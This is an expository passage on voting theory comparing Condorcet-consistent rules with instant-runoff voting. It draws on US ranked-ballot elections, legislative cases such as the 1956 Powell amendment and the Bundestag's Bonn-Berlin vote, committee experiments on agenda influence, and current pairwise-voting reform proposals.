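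### Middle candidates and cycles

One can judge how close each of the four races came to Black's single-peakedness condition by finding the candidate voters least often put last, counting only ballots that ranked at least two of the three candidates. If voters ranked at random, each candidate would be last on about a third of these ballots.

| Election | Candidate least often last | Share of these ballots placing them last |
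|---|---|---|
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | 6% |
| Burlington 2009 | Montroll | 13% |
| Oakland 2022 | Hutchinson | 29% |
| Minneapolis 2021 | Worlobah | 28% |

Alaska and Burlington each had a recognisable middle candidate, who was the Condorcet winner but received the fewest first-place votes. Oakland and Minneapolis, where the cycles occurred, had no middle candidate. Foley and Maskin point out that both cycles occurred in local contests, which tend to be less partisan. On this evidence, strong partisan sorting makes cycles less likely, but it does not stop IRV from eliminating the middle candidate.

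### Alaska in 2026

Todd and Volić's American data end in 2024. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) covers a large IRV election held in November 2026, when Alaskans also voted to keep the system. The winners for governor and US senator each had a majority of first-place votes, so both were Condorcet winners.

The House race went to transfers. Begich had 47.5% of first-place votes and beat the independent Bill Hill in the final round by 51.35% to 48.65%. Huang gives no pairwise table, but Begich was almost certainly the Condorcet winner. For either minor candidate, the Democrat or the Libertarian, to beat him head to head, about nine in ten of the voters who did not rank Begich first would have had to rank that candidate above him. So none of the three statewide races adds to the list of failures.

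### How much the disagreements matter

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, about 2,000 of them political. IMD's *New Report and Interactive Website* concludes that IRV has some logistical advantages, and that choosing between IRV and a Condorcet-consistent rule "will make little practical difference". American results are consistent with this, as IRV is known to have failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 183 races to 2022 that had one but no first-round majority.

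That average covers very different races. Of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, 41 are from New York City in 2021, which used IRV for its primaries, and most of the rest are for city offices. Both failures came in partisan contests with three strong candidates, and both were among the 13 races from Alaska and two from Burlington. The failure rate clearly depends on the kind of race, but it would be unfair to call it 2 in 15 by picking out those two places after the fact.

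Foley and Maskin would expect IRV to eliminate moderates early in these contests. In a polarised state, most Republicans prefer their party's nominee to a moderate Republican, and most Democrats prefer the Democratic nominee. If moderates foresee this and do not run, the rules will agree in recounts because the candidate who would have made them disagree was not on the ballot. Neither the 2004–2022 ballots nor any other set of IRV ballots can test whether this happens.

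Alaska's November 2022 election is some evidence against the idea that IRV regularly fails to elect the Condorcet winner in such races. The same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who received under 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and IRV elected her. Palin still received about 5,000 more first-place votes than Begich, so Republican voters seem not to have switched to Begich, even though the August result had shown that he had the better chance. Short ballots also narrowed the gap between the rules in simulations by McCune and colleagues, but how much they do so in real elections is uncertain.

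Maine uses IRV to award its presidential electors, and Graham-Squire and McCune note that a failure there would matter much more than one in a Minneapolis council race. Even a city election can have lasting consequences, though. Burlington abandoned IRV after the only IRV race there that a Condorcet winner is known to have lost.

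## Agendas in legislatures

Ranked ballots show how each voter would vote in every pairwise contest, but legislative roll calls show only the contests that the chamber held. If the options are a bill, an amended version of it and no bill, the chamber usually votes on the amendment first and then puts the surviving version against no bill, so one of the three pairwise contests never takes place. The best-known dispute about majority cycles in politics is over how one of these missing votes would have gone.

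### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives debated H.R. 7535, which offered the states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a New York Democrat, proposed denying the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then defeated the bill.

The political scientist William Riker made the case famous. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells his original essay, which sorts members into three blocs:

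| Bloc | Best outcome | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Any two of the blocs made a majority, so the amended bill beat the original, the original beat "no bill", and "no bill" beat the amended bill. "No bill" came last on the agenda and won, as the last option always does in a three-way cycle when voting is sincere. Riker warned that a legislator "could introduce an amendment to create such a paradox" and so defeat a bill that would otherwise pass.

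The tallies roughly fit this account. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, an entry in a database of congressional roll calls, records a 225 to 192 vote for the amendment. The amended bill then lost by 224 to 194. Republicans voted 148 to 46 for the amendment and 119 to 75 against the bill. With about 200 Republicans in the House, more than 60 must have voted for the amendment and then against the bill, as Riker's bloc does, but the party was far from united.

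### Three explanations of the same votes

Riker's cycle is only one explanation. Changing the ranking of a single bloc gives a different story with exactly the same roll calls.

| Explanation | Change to Riker's blocs | Pairwise results | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | None | Each option wins once | Three-way tie |
| Strategic Republicans | Republicans rank the original bill above the amended one | The original bill beats both others | Original bill |
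| No majority for aid | Southern Democrats rank no bill above the original bill | No bill beats both others | No bill |

If Republicans voted strategically, they supported an amendment they disliked in order to defeat the bill, and a Condorcet winner lost. If there was no majority for aid, the original bill would have failed even without the amendment.

In *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) points out that Riker changed his account. Riker first allowed for either a cycle or strategic voting by opponents of aid. He later dropped the natural cycle and revised both his explanation of the strategic voting and his estimates of members' preferences.

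### How much support the original bill had

An amendment of this kind is called a killer amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* sets three conditions for one: the original bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill beats the original, and the status quo beats the amended bill. Roll calls can confirm the last two but rarely the first, because the House hardly ever votes on the original bill after amending it.

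Krehbiel and Rivers (1990), Gilmour (2001) and Mackie doubted Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the bill before Powell amended it.

Judging by the final tally, Riker's argument requires few southern votes. Suppose all 194 members who voted for the amended bill would also have voted for the original. With 418 members voting, the original needed 210 votes, so 16 of the 224 opponents would have been enough. If voting was sincere, those 16 must also have opposed the amendment, because anyone who preferred the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one, must also have preferred no bill to the original. But some of the 194 may have been unwilling to fund segregated schools at all, and each of them would raise the number needed by one.

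The best evidence on the missing vote comes from whip counts, the tallies that party leaders keep of how members intend to vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found such counts in 2003. Enough southern Democrats were listed as "yes" or "leaning yes" on the unamended bill for it to pass easily. This strongly supports Riker, though telling a party whip that one is leaning towards a bill is easier than voting for it.

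The next year's events count against him. According to *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, in the Clarence Mitchell Papers, the House defeated an anti-segregation amendment to a new school bill in 1957, and the bill died anyway. So school aid failed in the House even without Powell's condition, as the objectors would expect. However, this was a different bill in a newly elected House.

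The three-option model also omits the Eisenhower administration's own programme, which the House rejected as a replacement for the bill by 262 votes to 158 on the same day in 1956 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Some of the 158 who supported it may have preferred aid on the administration's terms to no aid, and Riker's blocs don't account for them.

Based on the whip counts, the original bill more likely than not had a majority. The counts are much weaker evidence about whether Republicans sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original, which must be known to tell a cycle from a strategic defeat of a Condorcet winner.

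### Why supporters of aid did not vote the amendment down

Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment, if the original bill had majority support. They almost certainly knew of the danger. In March 1956, the Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* had already described a school construction bill as "slowly being strangled" by Powell's proposal.

Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, observe that some members apparently voted strategically on the amendment, while others who were equally able to did not. They explain that members also have to think about their constituents. A northern Democrat who votes against desegregation to get schools built has to explain her strategy to voters who see only a vote for segregation. A sincere vote may be safer, depending on what she believes about her colleagues and her district.

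Mackie replies that the same legislators voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1957, which he thinks refutes Riker's later version. The 1957 vote does show that constituents did not make such a vote impossible. But members' incentives had changed since 1956, because they had seen that year's bill fail, and a civil rights bill that reached the Senate in June 1957 gave them another way to show where they stood.

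The amendment did not always kill the bill, either. In 1960 the House added a similar Powell amendment to another school construction bill by 218 to 181, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*, and then passed the amended bill. The amended version beat having no bill, so there was no cycle of the kind Riker described.

### A search through fifty years of roll calls

Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for other killer amendments in every House roll call from 1953 to 2004. Members defeated 134 measures on final passage in those years, 26 of them after adopting an amendment by recorded vote.

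Finocchiaro and Jenkins narrowed down the 26 using NOMINATE scores, which place each member on a two-dimensional map based on their voting record. By Black's theorem, sincere voters with single-peaked preferences produce no cycle, so a killer amendment has to bring in a second issue. The vote on the amendment should therefore divide the House differently from the vote on the bill. To measure this, they drew the line on the map that best separates yes votes from no votes on each roll call and compared the angles. For the Powell amendment, the two lines differed by about 30 degrees.

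Six of the 26 cases failed the initial test of whether they involved two issues. Of the other 20, the authors judged twelve unlikely to be killer amendments, seven possible and only one, the Powell amendment, likely. After studying the history of the possible cases, they concluded that five in all looked like killer amendments, four of them new to the literature.

These tests can rule out a cycle, but they are weak evidence for one. All three explanations of the Powell votes involve the same yes and no votes by the same members, so any statistic computed from the roll calls is the same under each. Only outside evidence, such as a whip count, can distinguish them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins mention one rare exception from the nineteenth century, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary that came back for a vote in its original form two months after a race-related amendment had killed it.

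The search may also have missed cases. Leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they expect a killer amendment, in which case there is no roll call to find. Until the early 1970s, House rules also did not allow recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, where the House does most of its amending.

### Bonn or Berlin

The German Bundestag's vote of 20 June 1991 raises the same problem under a different procedure. After reunification, members had to decide where parliament and government should sit. The main options were to keep both in Bonn, move to Berlin, or split them, with parliament in Berlin and the government in Bonn. The Berlin motion was something of a compromise, since it left Bonn as an administrative centre.

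Members voted on the split first. The monthly Blätter gives 489 votes against separating the two institutions, with 18 abstentions. If turnout was the same as in the final vote, about 150 members supported the split. The chamber next rejected a motion to rule out any separation, then chose between the two cities. The Bundesregierung's *Bundestag session in 1991/Debate on seat of government/Vote* gives 337 votes for Berlin and 320 for Bonn. A 1998 book by Edinger and Nacos, cited in United Church of God's *A Decisive Decision*, gives Berlin 338.

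The Bundestag held only one pairwise contest, Berlin against Bonn. The 489 votes against the split do not show that it would have lost to either city head-to-head, because a member who preferred the split to one city could still vote against it in the hope that the other would win. The economist Wolfgang Leininger reconstructed members' preferences in *The Fatal Vote* (1993), and any such reconstruction depends on where the split's opponents ranked it. The table shows three possibilities that fit the tallies, assuming 657 members, 150 of whom favoured the split.

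| Assumed rankings | Copeland | Amendment procedure | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The split's supporters came equally from both camps, and everyone else ranked it second | Split | Split | Berlin | Split |
| Everyone but its supporters ranked the split last | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| All its supporters later voted for Berlin, and everyone else ranked it second except ten Berlin voters, who ranked it last | Three-way tie | Whichever enters last | Berlin | Split |

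In the top row, the split beats Berlin by 395 to 262 and Bonn by 412 to 245, so it is the Condorcet winner, though the Bundestag rejected it at the start. In the bottom row, the split beats Berlin, Berlin beats Bonn, and Bonn beats the split by 330 to 327. IRV elects Berlin in both rows, because it eliminates the split, which has the fewest first places, and the last round then repeats the Bundestag's actual vote between Berlin and Bonn. If members had voted once, each for their favourite, Bonn could have come first, provided that about 85 or more of the split's supporters later backed Berlin.

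The middle row may well be closest to the truth, since many members thought that separating government from parliament was unworkable. But the order of voting was poorly suited to showing which row is most accurate. Kleiner and Moldovanu's result for sincere voters requires each vote to be on an option at one end of the line, and the Bundestag voted first on the middle option.

### Which parliaments use which procedure

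*Abstimmungen im Bundestag und der Weimarer Republik* (2019), an article on votes in German parliaments, reports that the amendment procedure is usual in English-speaking countries, parts of Scandinavia and Switzerland. Most parliaments in continental Europe, and the European Parliament, use the successive procedure, following the French model. The article attributes the difference between the procedures associated with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the French revolutionary Mirabeau to translation errors.

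Rasch, in *Minority Rights and Majority Rule*, also finds that most European parliaments use the successive procedure, and Bredereck and colleagues also report that the US Congress and the British Parliament use the amendment procedure. The House and Senate held 1,030 votes to amend or approve bills during the two years of the 112th Congress.

No one person simply chooses the voting order in the US House or the German Bundestag. The House always votes on the status quo last. The majority party's power lies in deciding which amendments members may offer. It does this by controlling who gets to speak and, increasingly since the 1980s, through special rules that restrict amendments to a particular bill. The Bundestag normally votes first on the motion that goes furthest. This tends to put an option at one end of the line first, as Kleiner and Moldovanu's result requires, but the Bonn–Berlin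 vote did not follow that pattern.

Insincere voting also seems to be less common than theory allows. In an earlier study of a Norwegian vote from 1988, Rasch found that at most two of 157 members had voted insincerely.

### Whether cycles are rare or only hidden

Riker thought that cycles were widespread in politics, and that democratic outcomes were therefore often arbitrary. Apart from the Powell amendment, his examples included the Wilmot Proviso of the 1840s, which would have banned slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. The House had three options: President Polk's request for money to settle the war, the same request with the ban attached, or no money. Mackie examines each of Riker's cases and rejects them all.

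In *Public Choice Defended*, the law professor Saul Levmore accepts Mackie's history for the sake of argument but not his conclusion. He argues that Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Two disciplined parties limit the range of preferences, members can usually divide a question into parts, and each vote offers only two choices, so no cycle can appear in the record. He expects to find more cycles in families, classrooms and crowded presidential primaries.

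The ranked ballots in the previous section give some support to his view of small groups, because the online polls lacked a Condorcet winner far more often than the public elections did. They are evidence against his view of public elections, since nearly every race had a Condorcet winner.

Levmore makes a better argument, which concerns options that have not yet been proposed. Suppose a legislature would choose Egypt over Greece and Turkey as the recipient of a billion dollars in aid. Egypt's opponents can propose giving it the money on condition that it be spent in the United States, or giving it $1.2 billion, and can keep making new proposals until one splits the majority. Mackie regards cycles among such similar proposals as mostly harmless. Levmore answers that the extra $200 million matters a great deal to anyone whose own project loses its funding as a result.

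Data on fixed sets of options support only limited conclusions about the influence of agendas. Bredereck and colleagues tested both parliamentary procedures on real-world preferences and found that changing the order typically could not make a chosen option win. Under the amendment procedure, at least, one would expect this if nearly every set of preferences has a Condorcet winner. But Powell gained his influence in 1956 by adding an option, not by reordering the votes, and the House's ordinary rules put that option ahead of the vote on the bill.

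## Committee experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the agenda and assign preferences to voters, so they know which option is the Condorcet winner before anyone votes. Nobody had this information about the school bill that Powell amended. This line of research began outside the laboratory, with a flying club that needed new aircraft.

### A flying club chooses a fleet

The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. It asked the economist Charles Plott and Michael Levine, a law professor, for an orderly procedure. They recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members were to choose among these by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine used what they knew of other members' wishes from earlier meetings to write an agenda that they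 expected to end with the fleet they favoured.

The club chose the fleet that the agenda was designed to produce, although another fleet was a Condorcet winner, according to Palfrey's survey of laboratory work on voting, *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014). Levine and Plott sent members a questionnaire after the decision to learn more about their preferences. There was only one meeting, and no second group voted under a different agenda, so the questionnaire is the main evidence that the agenda changed the outcome.

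Accounts of the members' reaction conflict. The economist Charles Holt wrote in 2003 that the club's president repeatedly tried to depart from the agenda, and that the club asked both men to resign after they published their story. Plott denied this in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, saying that he had never been a member, that the club congratulated Levine on a job well done, and that nobody asked for a resignation. But the 1978 article calls it a club "in which we held membership", so Plott's later memory is doubtful on at least one point. Holt may also have been repeating an anecdote.

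### Why the Condorcet winner could lose

If every vote had matched one fleet against another, sincere members would have chosen the Condorcet winner in any order. Levine and Plott's agenda instead had members choose between groups of options. Palfrey illustrates such an agenda with three economists choosing a restaurant, who vote separately on price and on cuisine. Suppose they rank the four possibilities like this:

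| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expensive Italian | Cheap Italian | Expensive American | Cheap American |
| 2 | Expensive American | Cheap Italian | Expensive Italian | Cheap American |
| 3 | Cheap Italian | Expensive Italian | Cheap American | Expensive American |

The cheap Italian restaurant beats both expensive restaurants by 2 to 1 and the cheap American one by 3 to 0. If the three diners vote on price first, and each backs the price of her favourite restaurant, "expensive" wins by 2 to 1. They then choose Italian by 2 to 1 and go to the expensive Italian restaurant. If they vote on cuisine first, Italian wins, and the cheap Italian restaurant then beats the expensive one.

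Voter 2 prefers cheap Italian to expensive Italian, so she has a reason to vote for "cheap", which could prevent the first result. To see this, she has to know that the other two will choose Italian in the second vote. Information about other people's preferences is therefore crucial in these experiments.

### Twenty-one voters and five options

Plott and Levine studied the problem in the laboratory with a committee of 21 people who had to choose one of five options. Each member's payment depended on which option won. A beat every other option, E lost to every other, and B, C and D formed a majority cycle. Copeland's method would have given A four wins, B, C and D two each, and E none.

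The researchers then varied the agenda. One agenda began with a vote between two groups of options, A and B against C, D and E. If the first group won, members voted between A and B. If the second won, they voted between C and the pair D and E, and then, if necessary, between D and E. A chair ran the discussion under strict rules that banned threats, promises of payment and trial votes on later stages. Members could say which options they liked but not how much money they would earn from each.

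To predict the results, Plott and Levine assumed that each member follows one of three rules of thumb when choosing between two groups:

- compare the best option in each group;
- compare the worst option in each group;
- compare the average value of the options in each group.

Suppose a member would earn $10 from C, $8 from A, $6 from B, $4 from D and $1 from E. In the first vote above, she chooses C, D, E under the first rule because it includes the $10 option. Under the other two rules she chooses A, B, because its worst option pays $6 rather than $1 and its average is $7 rather than $5. An organiser who wants to stop A can therefore put it in the same group as E to drive away members who follow either of those two rules.

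Plott and Levine estimated from pilot sessions how often people used each rule, and used those estimates to design the main agendas. In most of the agendas, the model predicted that an option other than A would win. Palfrey reports that the model was generally successful under every agenda but one, although it tended to underestimate the winning margins. This is stronger evidence than the flying club provides, because the preferences stayed the same while the agenda changed, and the predictions came from earlier data.

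A won in the exceptional committee, the only one that the researchers allowed to take a trial vote on a later stage. Members learned from the trial vote roughly how the others would vote. As the Condorcet winner, A would have won under every agenda if members had had full information and worked backwards from the last vote. One committee is not enough to show that the trial vote caused the result, but Palfrey reasonably concludes that the experiment does not refute the theory of strategic voting, because most of the committees lacked the information the theory assumes.

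The limits on conversation also matter. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up by Cohen and colleagues, described the effect of the agenda as clearly established only where the rules severely restricted communication. Their experiments with grouped votes mostly agreed with the earlier ones.

### Do people look ahead?

Later researchers studied pairwise agendas, where every vote is between two single options. Palfrey counted only three such experiments on strategic voting after the 1970s, so the evidence is limited.

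Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, tried to make looking ahead as easy as possible. Each committee had one human member and four computer programs, and the human knew the programs' rankings and that they would vote sincerely. The agendas had four, six or eight options, and so three, five or seven votes. Participants could practise without pay as often as they liked, and did so about five times on average.

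Under all three agendas, committees reached the sincere-voting outcome more often than the strategic one. Longer agendas produced more results that fitted neither theory. Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern, however, because committees reached the strategic outcome most often with six options, not four. People who practised more were no more likely to vote strategically. Palfrey suggests that the computers may have influenced the results, because participants who learned that the other four members voted sincerely might have copied them.

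Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had nine human voters choose among three options, A, B and C, over ten rounds. Members voted first between A and C, then between the winner and B.

| Members | Ranking | First vote if sincere | First vote if looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B | A | C |
| 3 | C, B, A | C | C |
| 3 | B, A, C | A | A |

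If everyone votes sincerely, A beats C by 6 to 3 and then loses to B by 6 to 3. If the three members in the top row look ahead, they vote for C, which beats A and then B, each by 6 to 3. This gives them their second choice instead of their last. Only two of the three need to switch, since C would still win the first vote by 5 to 4.

Copeland's method, IRV and the Borda count would all produce a three-way tie here, because each option has three first places, three second places and three last places. Only the agenda and the voters' foresight can determine the winner. The rankings have the same structure as those in Riker's account of the Powell amendment, with A as the amended bill, C as the original and B as no bill. The members in the top row correspond to the northern Democrats.

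In the first round, none of the 24 people in that position, across eight sessions, voted for C. All three of Plott and Levine's rules of thumb predict a vote for A, so the result cannot show which rule people used, but it is clear evidence against foresight in a first attempt.

This changed with experience. In five sessions, members kept the same preferences from round to round until the group chose C, and then received new ones. Preferences stayed the same for at least two rounds in ten runs, and all ten ended with C, whether or not members knew how many people held each ranking. In the remaining sessions, preferences changed every round, and groups chose C only if they had that information. Eckel and Holt conclude that repeating the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than publishing them did.

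The group chose C in all ten runs, but the researchers changed the preferences as soon as it did, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would have kept choosing C. Some individuals also never learned to look ahead. Holt and Lisa Anderson later turned the idea into a teaching exercise, *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (1999), in which students vote on which projects to fund and then work out in discussion how agendas and strategic votes can change the result.

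### Committees that make their own proposals

In many committees, members can propose options during the meeting. Fiorina and Plott studied this in 1978 with 65 committees of five. The options were points on a grid, and a member earned more the closer the final point was to her own ideal point. Anyone could propose a point to replace the current one, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

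When there was a Condorcet winner, committees seldom chose it exactly (7 of 40 meetings in one series and 3 of 10 in another), but they usually chose a point nearby. In the second series, the average result was (60, 72) and the Condorcet winner was (61, 69). Higher payments brought the results closer together. In a third series, the researchers moved one member's ideal point slightly so that no Condorcet winner existed, and the results still clustered in the same way. Palfrey considers this perhaps the most important finding, since many theorists had expected that almost anything could happen without a Condorcet winner. Plott later reproduced the basic result with groups of 23 to 45.

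Control over proposals affected the results. When Kormendi and Plott gave one member the power to block any proposal, the groups settled between the Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point, as theory predicts. In experiments by Eavey and Miller, a member who controlled the proposals got a better result for themselves than the median voter's favourite, but not the best that the other members' payoffs would have allowed. These findings fit the congressional cases, in which the power to decide what came to a vote mattered more than the order of the votes.

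Another experiment by Eavey and Miller gives reason to doubt that people naturally regard the Condorcet winner as the right choice. They designed payoffs so that the Condorcet winner differed from a fair option, which gave every member a reasonable amount. Small committees chose the fair option 8 times out of 10 and the Condorcet winner twice. Salant and Goodstein offered an explanation that doesn't involve fairness. If members ignore small gains, a majority may not replace one option with a slightly better one. Using a threshold estimated from their own experiment, they found that only the fair option and the Condorcet winner would be stable in Eavey and Miller's committees. Under either explanation, the result depended on the size of members' gains and losses, which Copeland's method and sequential pairwise voting don't take into account.

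### How people judge the winner

Very little research has tested how the public understands or judges a winner chosen by pairwise wins compared with an IRV winner. The experiments described here measured votes and outcomes, and none of the committees used Copeland's method. They don't show whether voters would accept someone like Montroll in Burlington, who beat both main rivals one-on-one but had the fewest first-choice votes of the three.

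The closest evidence concerns procedures. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* showed that a designer can steer a group's choice by arranging subcommittees, chairs and voting rules, and that participants considered the process fair. If Plott's account is right, the flying club was also content with an agenda designed to steer it. People's sense that a vote was fair is therefore poor evidence that the rule served them well. A direct test could show people the same real ballots, tell some the pairwise results and others the IRV rounds, and ask whether the declared winner deserved to win.

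### From nine voters to an electorate

Because the researchers assigned both preferences and agendas, these experiments can show that an agenda caused a result. The results are harder to apply to public elections. In Eckel and Holt's committee, two voters out of nine can change the outcome, so each has a good reason to think ahead. One voter among a million lacks that reason, although a party could plan ahead and advise its supporters.

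Voters also have less opportunity to learn than participants in the experiments, because they rarely face the same options with the same preferences several times in a row. The first round, in which nobody looked ahead, is therefore probably a better guide to a one-off public vote than the later rounds. Legislators fall in between, since they vote often and know their colleagues but seldom see the same bill ten times.

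A public election under sequential pairwise voting would also probably use one ranked ballot instead of a series of votes. The members in the top row of Eckel and Holt's table could still elect C by ranking it above A, but they would have to decide before seeing any result. The committee experiments did not test whether people would do this on a ranked ballot.

Eckel and Holt built a majority cycle into their design. Foresight would seldom matter in public elections, because nearly all of those in the recounts had a Condorcet winner, who wins a pairwise agenda whether or not voters look ahead. Plott and Levine's committees passed over a Condorcet winner because they voted on groups of options, so that result does not depend on a cycle at the top.

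## Where the pairwise rules are used or proposed

Sports leagues routinely use Copeland's method and legislatures use sequential pairwise voting, but no government is known to fill a public office by either. In recent years, American reformers have drafted several proposals for using pairwise counting in public elections.

### From a convent to a Michigan seminar

Ramon Llull described both rules. In his novel *Blanquerna*, written around 1283, the nuns of a convent choose an abbess by comparing every pair of candidates and electing the one with the most wins. In his treatise *De arte eleccionis*, from 1299, the loser of each comparison drops out and the winner meets the next candidate. With nine candidates, the first procedure takes 36 comparisons and the second eight. The political scientist Josep Colomer, who compared the texts, dates the most-wins rule to before 1299 and treats the eliminations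 as Llull's later idea, although Plus Magazine and other popular accounts date the most-wins rule to 1299.

Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century cardinal, copied out the 1299 treatise, but the procedure he designed for electing the Holy Roman Emperor adds up points for rank positions, as the Borda count does.

Copeland, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, presented his rule in 1951 to a seminar there on mathematics in the social sciences. He never published the lecture, which he called "A 'Reasonable' Social Welfare Function." The title seems to be a reply to Kenneth Arrow, who had just used "social welfare function" to mean any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and had proved that no such rule can meet a short list of plausible conditions.

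### Chess, football and figure skating

Chess tournaments have given one point for a win and half a point for a draw since the middle of the nineteenth century. England's Football League considered counting only wins when it began in 1888, then settled on two points for a win and one for a draw, double the chess scale. A league table on either scale ranks the players or teams by Copeland score.

Leagues are a weaker precedent for elections than they look, because each match is a separate event and a team normally gains nothing by losing one. In an election, all the pairwise results come from the same ballots, and a voter can hurt a strong rival of their favorite candidate in several contests at once by ranking that rival last.

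Figure skating comes closer, because its judges ranked the skaters. The International Skating Union adopted the one-by-one rule in 1998. A skater beat every rival whom most of the judges placed below her, and ties went to the skater with the most judges in her favour, summed over all comparisons. This is Copeland's method with a Borda tie-break. The Union wanted to stop two skaters from changing places after a third had skated, which had embarrassed it at the 1997 European Championships. Copeland's method doesn't guarantee this. In the five-voter election, C's entry turns a three-way tie among A, B and D into a two-way tie between A and B.

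The Union replaced the rule in 2004 for a different reason. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said she had come under pressure to favour the Russian pair, who won by five judges to four. Under the new system, judges award points for each part of a performance instead of ranking the skaters.

### Clubs, a Michigan city and Swiss referendums

Democracy Chronicles' *Voting in Organizations, Clubs, Meetings and Families* recommends sequential pairwise voting for small groups, but clubs or professional bodies that elect their officers this way are hard to find. Many meetings apply the same procedure to proposals when they vote on an amendment before the main motion. Debian, a free-software project, has long elected its leader by Schulze's method, a more complex Condorcet-consistent rule.

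The closest precedent for these rules in American public elections is probably Marquette, Michigan, which used Nanson's rule in the 1920s. Nanson's rule is Condorcet-consistent, but officials apply it using Borda totals, without counting pairwise wins.

Swiss voters vote directly on pairs of options, though on laws rather than candidates. When parliament answers a citizens' initiative with a counter-proposal, the ballot has asked three questions since 1987: whether voters prefer the initiative to the status quo, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to the status quo, and which of the two they would choose if both pass. These questions cover every pair, and an option that beats the other two always wins. In a majority cycle, exactly one of the two proposals beats the status quo, and it becomes law regardless of the answer to the third question.

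### A round robin before the final

Foley's 2021 proposal uses Copeland's method to pick two finalists for a November election. All the candidates run in one September primary with ranked ballots, and the two with the most pairwise wins advance. Ties are settled by votes for minus votes against. California already sends two candidates to November, but it picks the two with the most votes in a primary where each voter names only one candidate.

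In Foley's main example, voters in a right-leaning state split their first choices among a Populist (31%), a Progressive (25%), a Conservative (24%) and a Liberal (20%). California's system would put the Populist and the Progressive on the November ballot, and the Populist would win 55 to 45. IRV would produce the same final two and the same winner. But the Conservative beats all three rivals one-on-one, and the Liberal loses only to the Conservative, so a round-robin primary would put the Conservative and the Liberal on the November ballot.

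A second vote also improves on the Borda tie-break. In the cycle of x, y and z, y has the highest Borda total and x the next highest. A Borda tie-break elects y, but x wins a second vote between the two by 66 to 34.

The second place on the ballot is less secure. In Foley's five-candidate example, the Conservative beats everyone, and the Liberal, the Opportunist and the Populist tie for second. As before, the tie-break picks the Liberal if the Progressive runs and the Opportunist if the Progressive withdraws. The Conservative would beat either of them by 60 to 40, so the Progressive's withdrawal would change the winner only if many voters changed their minds during the autumn campaign.

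### Consensus Choice Voting and Ranked Robin

Most of the other proposals need only one general election. According to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *IMD Affiliates Launch New Electoral Reform Organization*, the voting theorists Holliday and Eric Pacuit helped launch a nonprofit, Better Choices for Democracy. It campaigns for Consensus Choice Voting, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaks ties by smallest loss. For four candidates, this is the rule Holliday derived from his five axioms.

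Foley argues for it publicly in Social Impact Review's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*. He would replace party primaries with a single primary that sends three to five candidates to November. By his count, 25 Republican senators, including Ted Cruz and Mike Lee, first won a primary against someone most November voters would have preferred. Nobody collected ranked ballots in those races, so the count depends on his judgment of how voters would have ranked the candidates. The count is also a better argument against party primaries than against IRV. A top-four primary like Alaska's would have let many of the defeated moderates reach November, although IRV might then have eliminated some of them.

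Foley and Holliday disagree about whether beating the other front-runner should matter more in the tie-break than coming close to beating everyone. Holliday's rule can elect a candidate who lost to another of the tied candidates. In *Bracket Voting*, Foley objects that a majority prefers the rejected candidate to the winner, and would compare only the tied candidates' losses to each other.

The Equal Vote Coalition promotes Ranked Robin, a rule similar to Copeland's method. Voters may give several candidates the same rank, unranked candidates count as last, and the candidate with the most pairwise wins is elected. The coalition's page, *Ranked Robin*, leaves the tie-breaks to a wiki, which is a significant omission because Copeland's method often ties when there is no Condorcet winner.

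Equal Vote points out that each polling place can count its own pairwise results, and officials can then add them up. In an IRV count, officials have to bring the ballots or their full rankings together first, because no one knows which second choices will matter until the eliminations begin. The group also admits that hand counts are more complicated than for some other methods, and that pairwise voting may not fit laws that define a "vote" as support for one candidate.

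### A bill in Vermont

The Vermont Legislature's *H.363* (2025) would let towns, cities and villages adopt a pairwise rule for single-seat offices. A candidate with a majority of first-place votes wins. Otherwise, officials compare every pair of candidates, and a candidate who beats every other wins. If no one does, the winner is whichever of the two candidates with the most first-place votes beats the other. Each polling place would have to publish the count for every pair.

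The bill's rule is Condorcet-consistent, but it isn't Copeland's method. With three candidates, the fallback always gives the same winner as IRV, which also removes the candidate with the fewest first places and compares the other two. With more candidates, it can choose badly. Suppose two candidates on opposite wings have 30% and 25% of first places, and three centrists with 15% each form a majority cycle. If every voter outside a wing prefers all three centrists to that wing's candidate, each centrist beats both wing candidates. Copeland's method would then elect a centrist, but the bill would elect one of the wing candidates.

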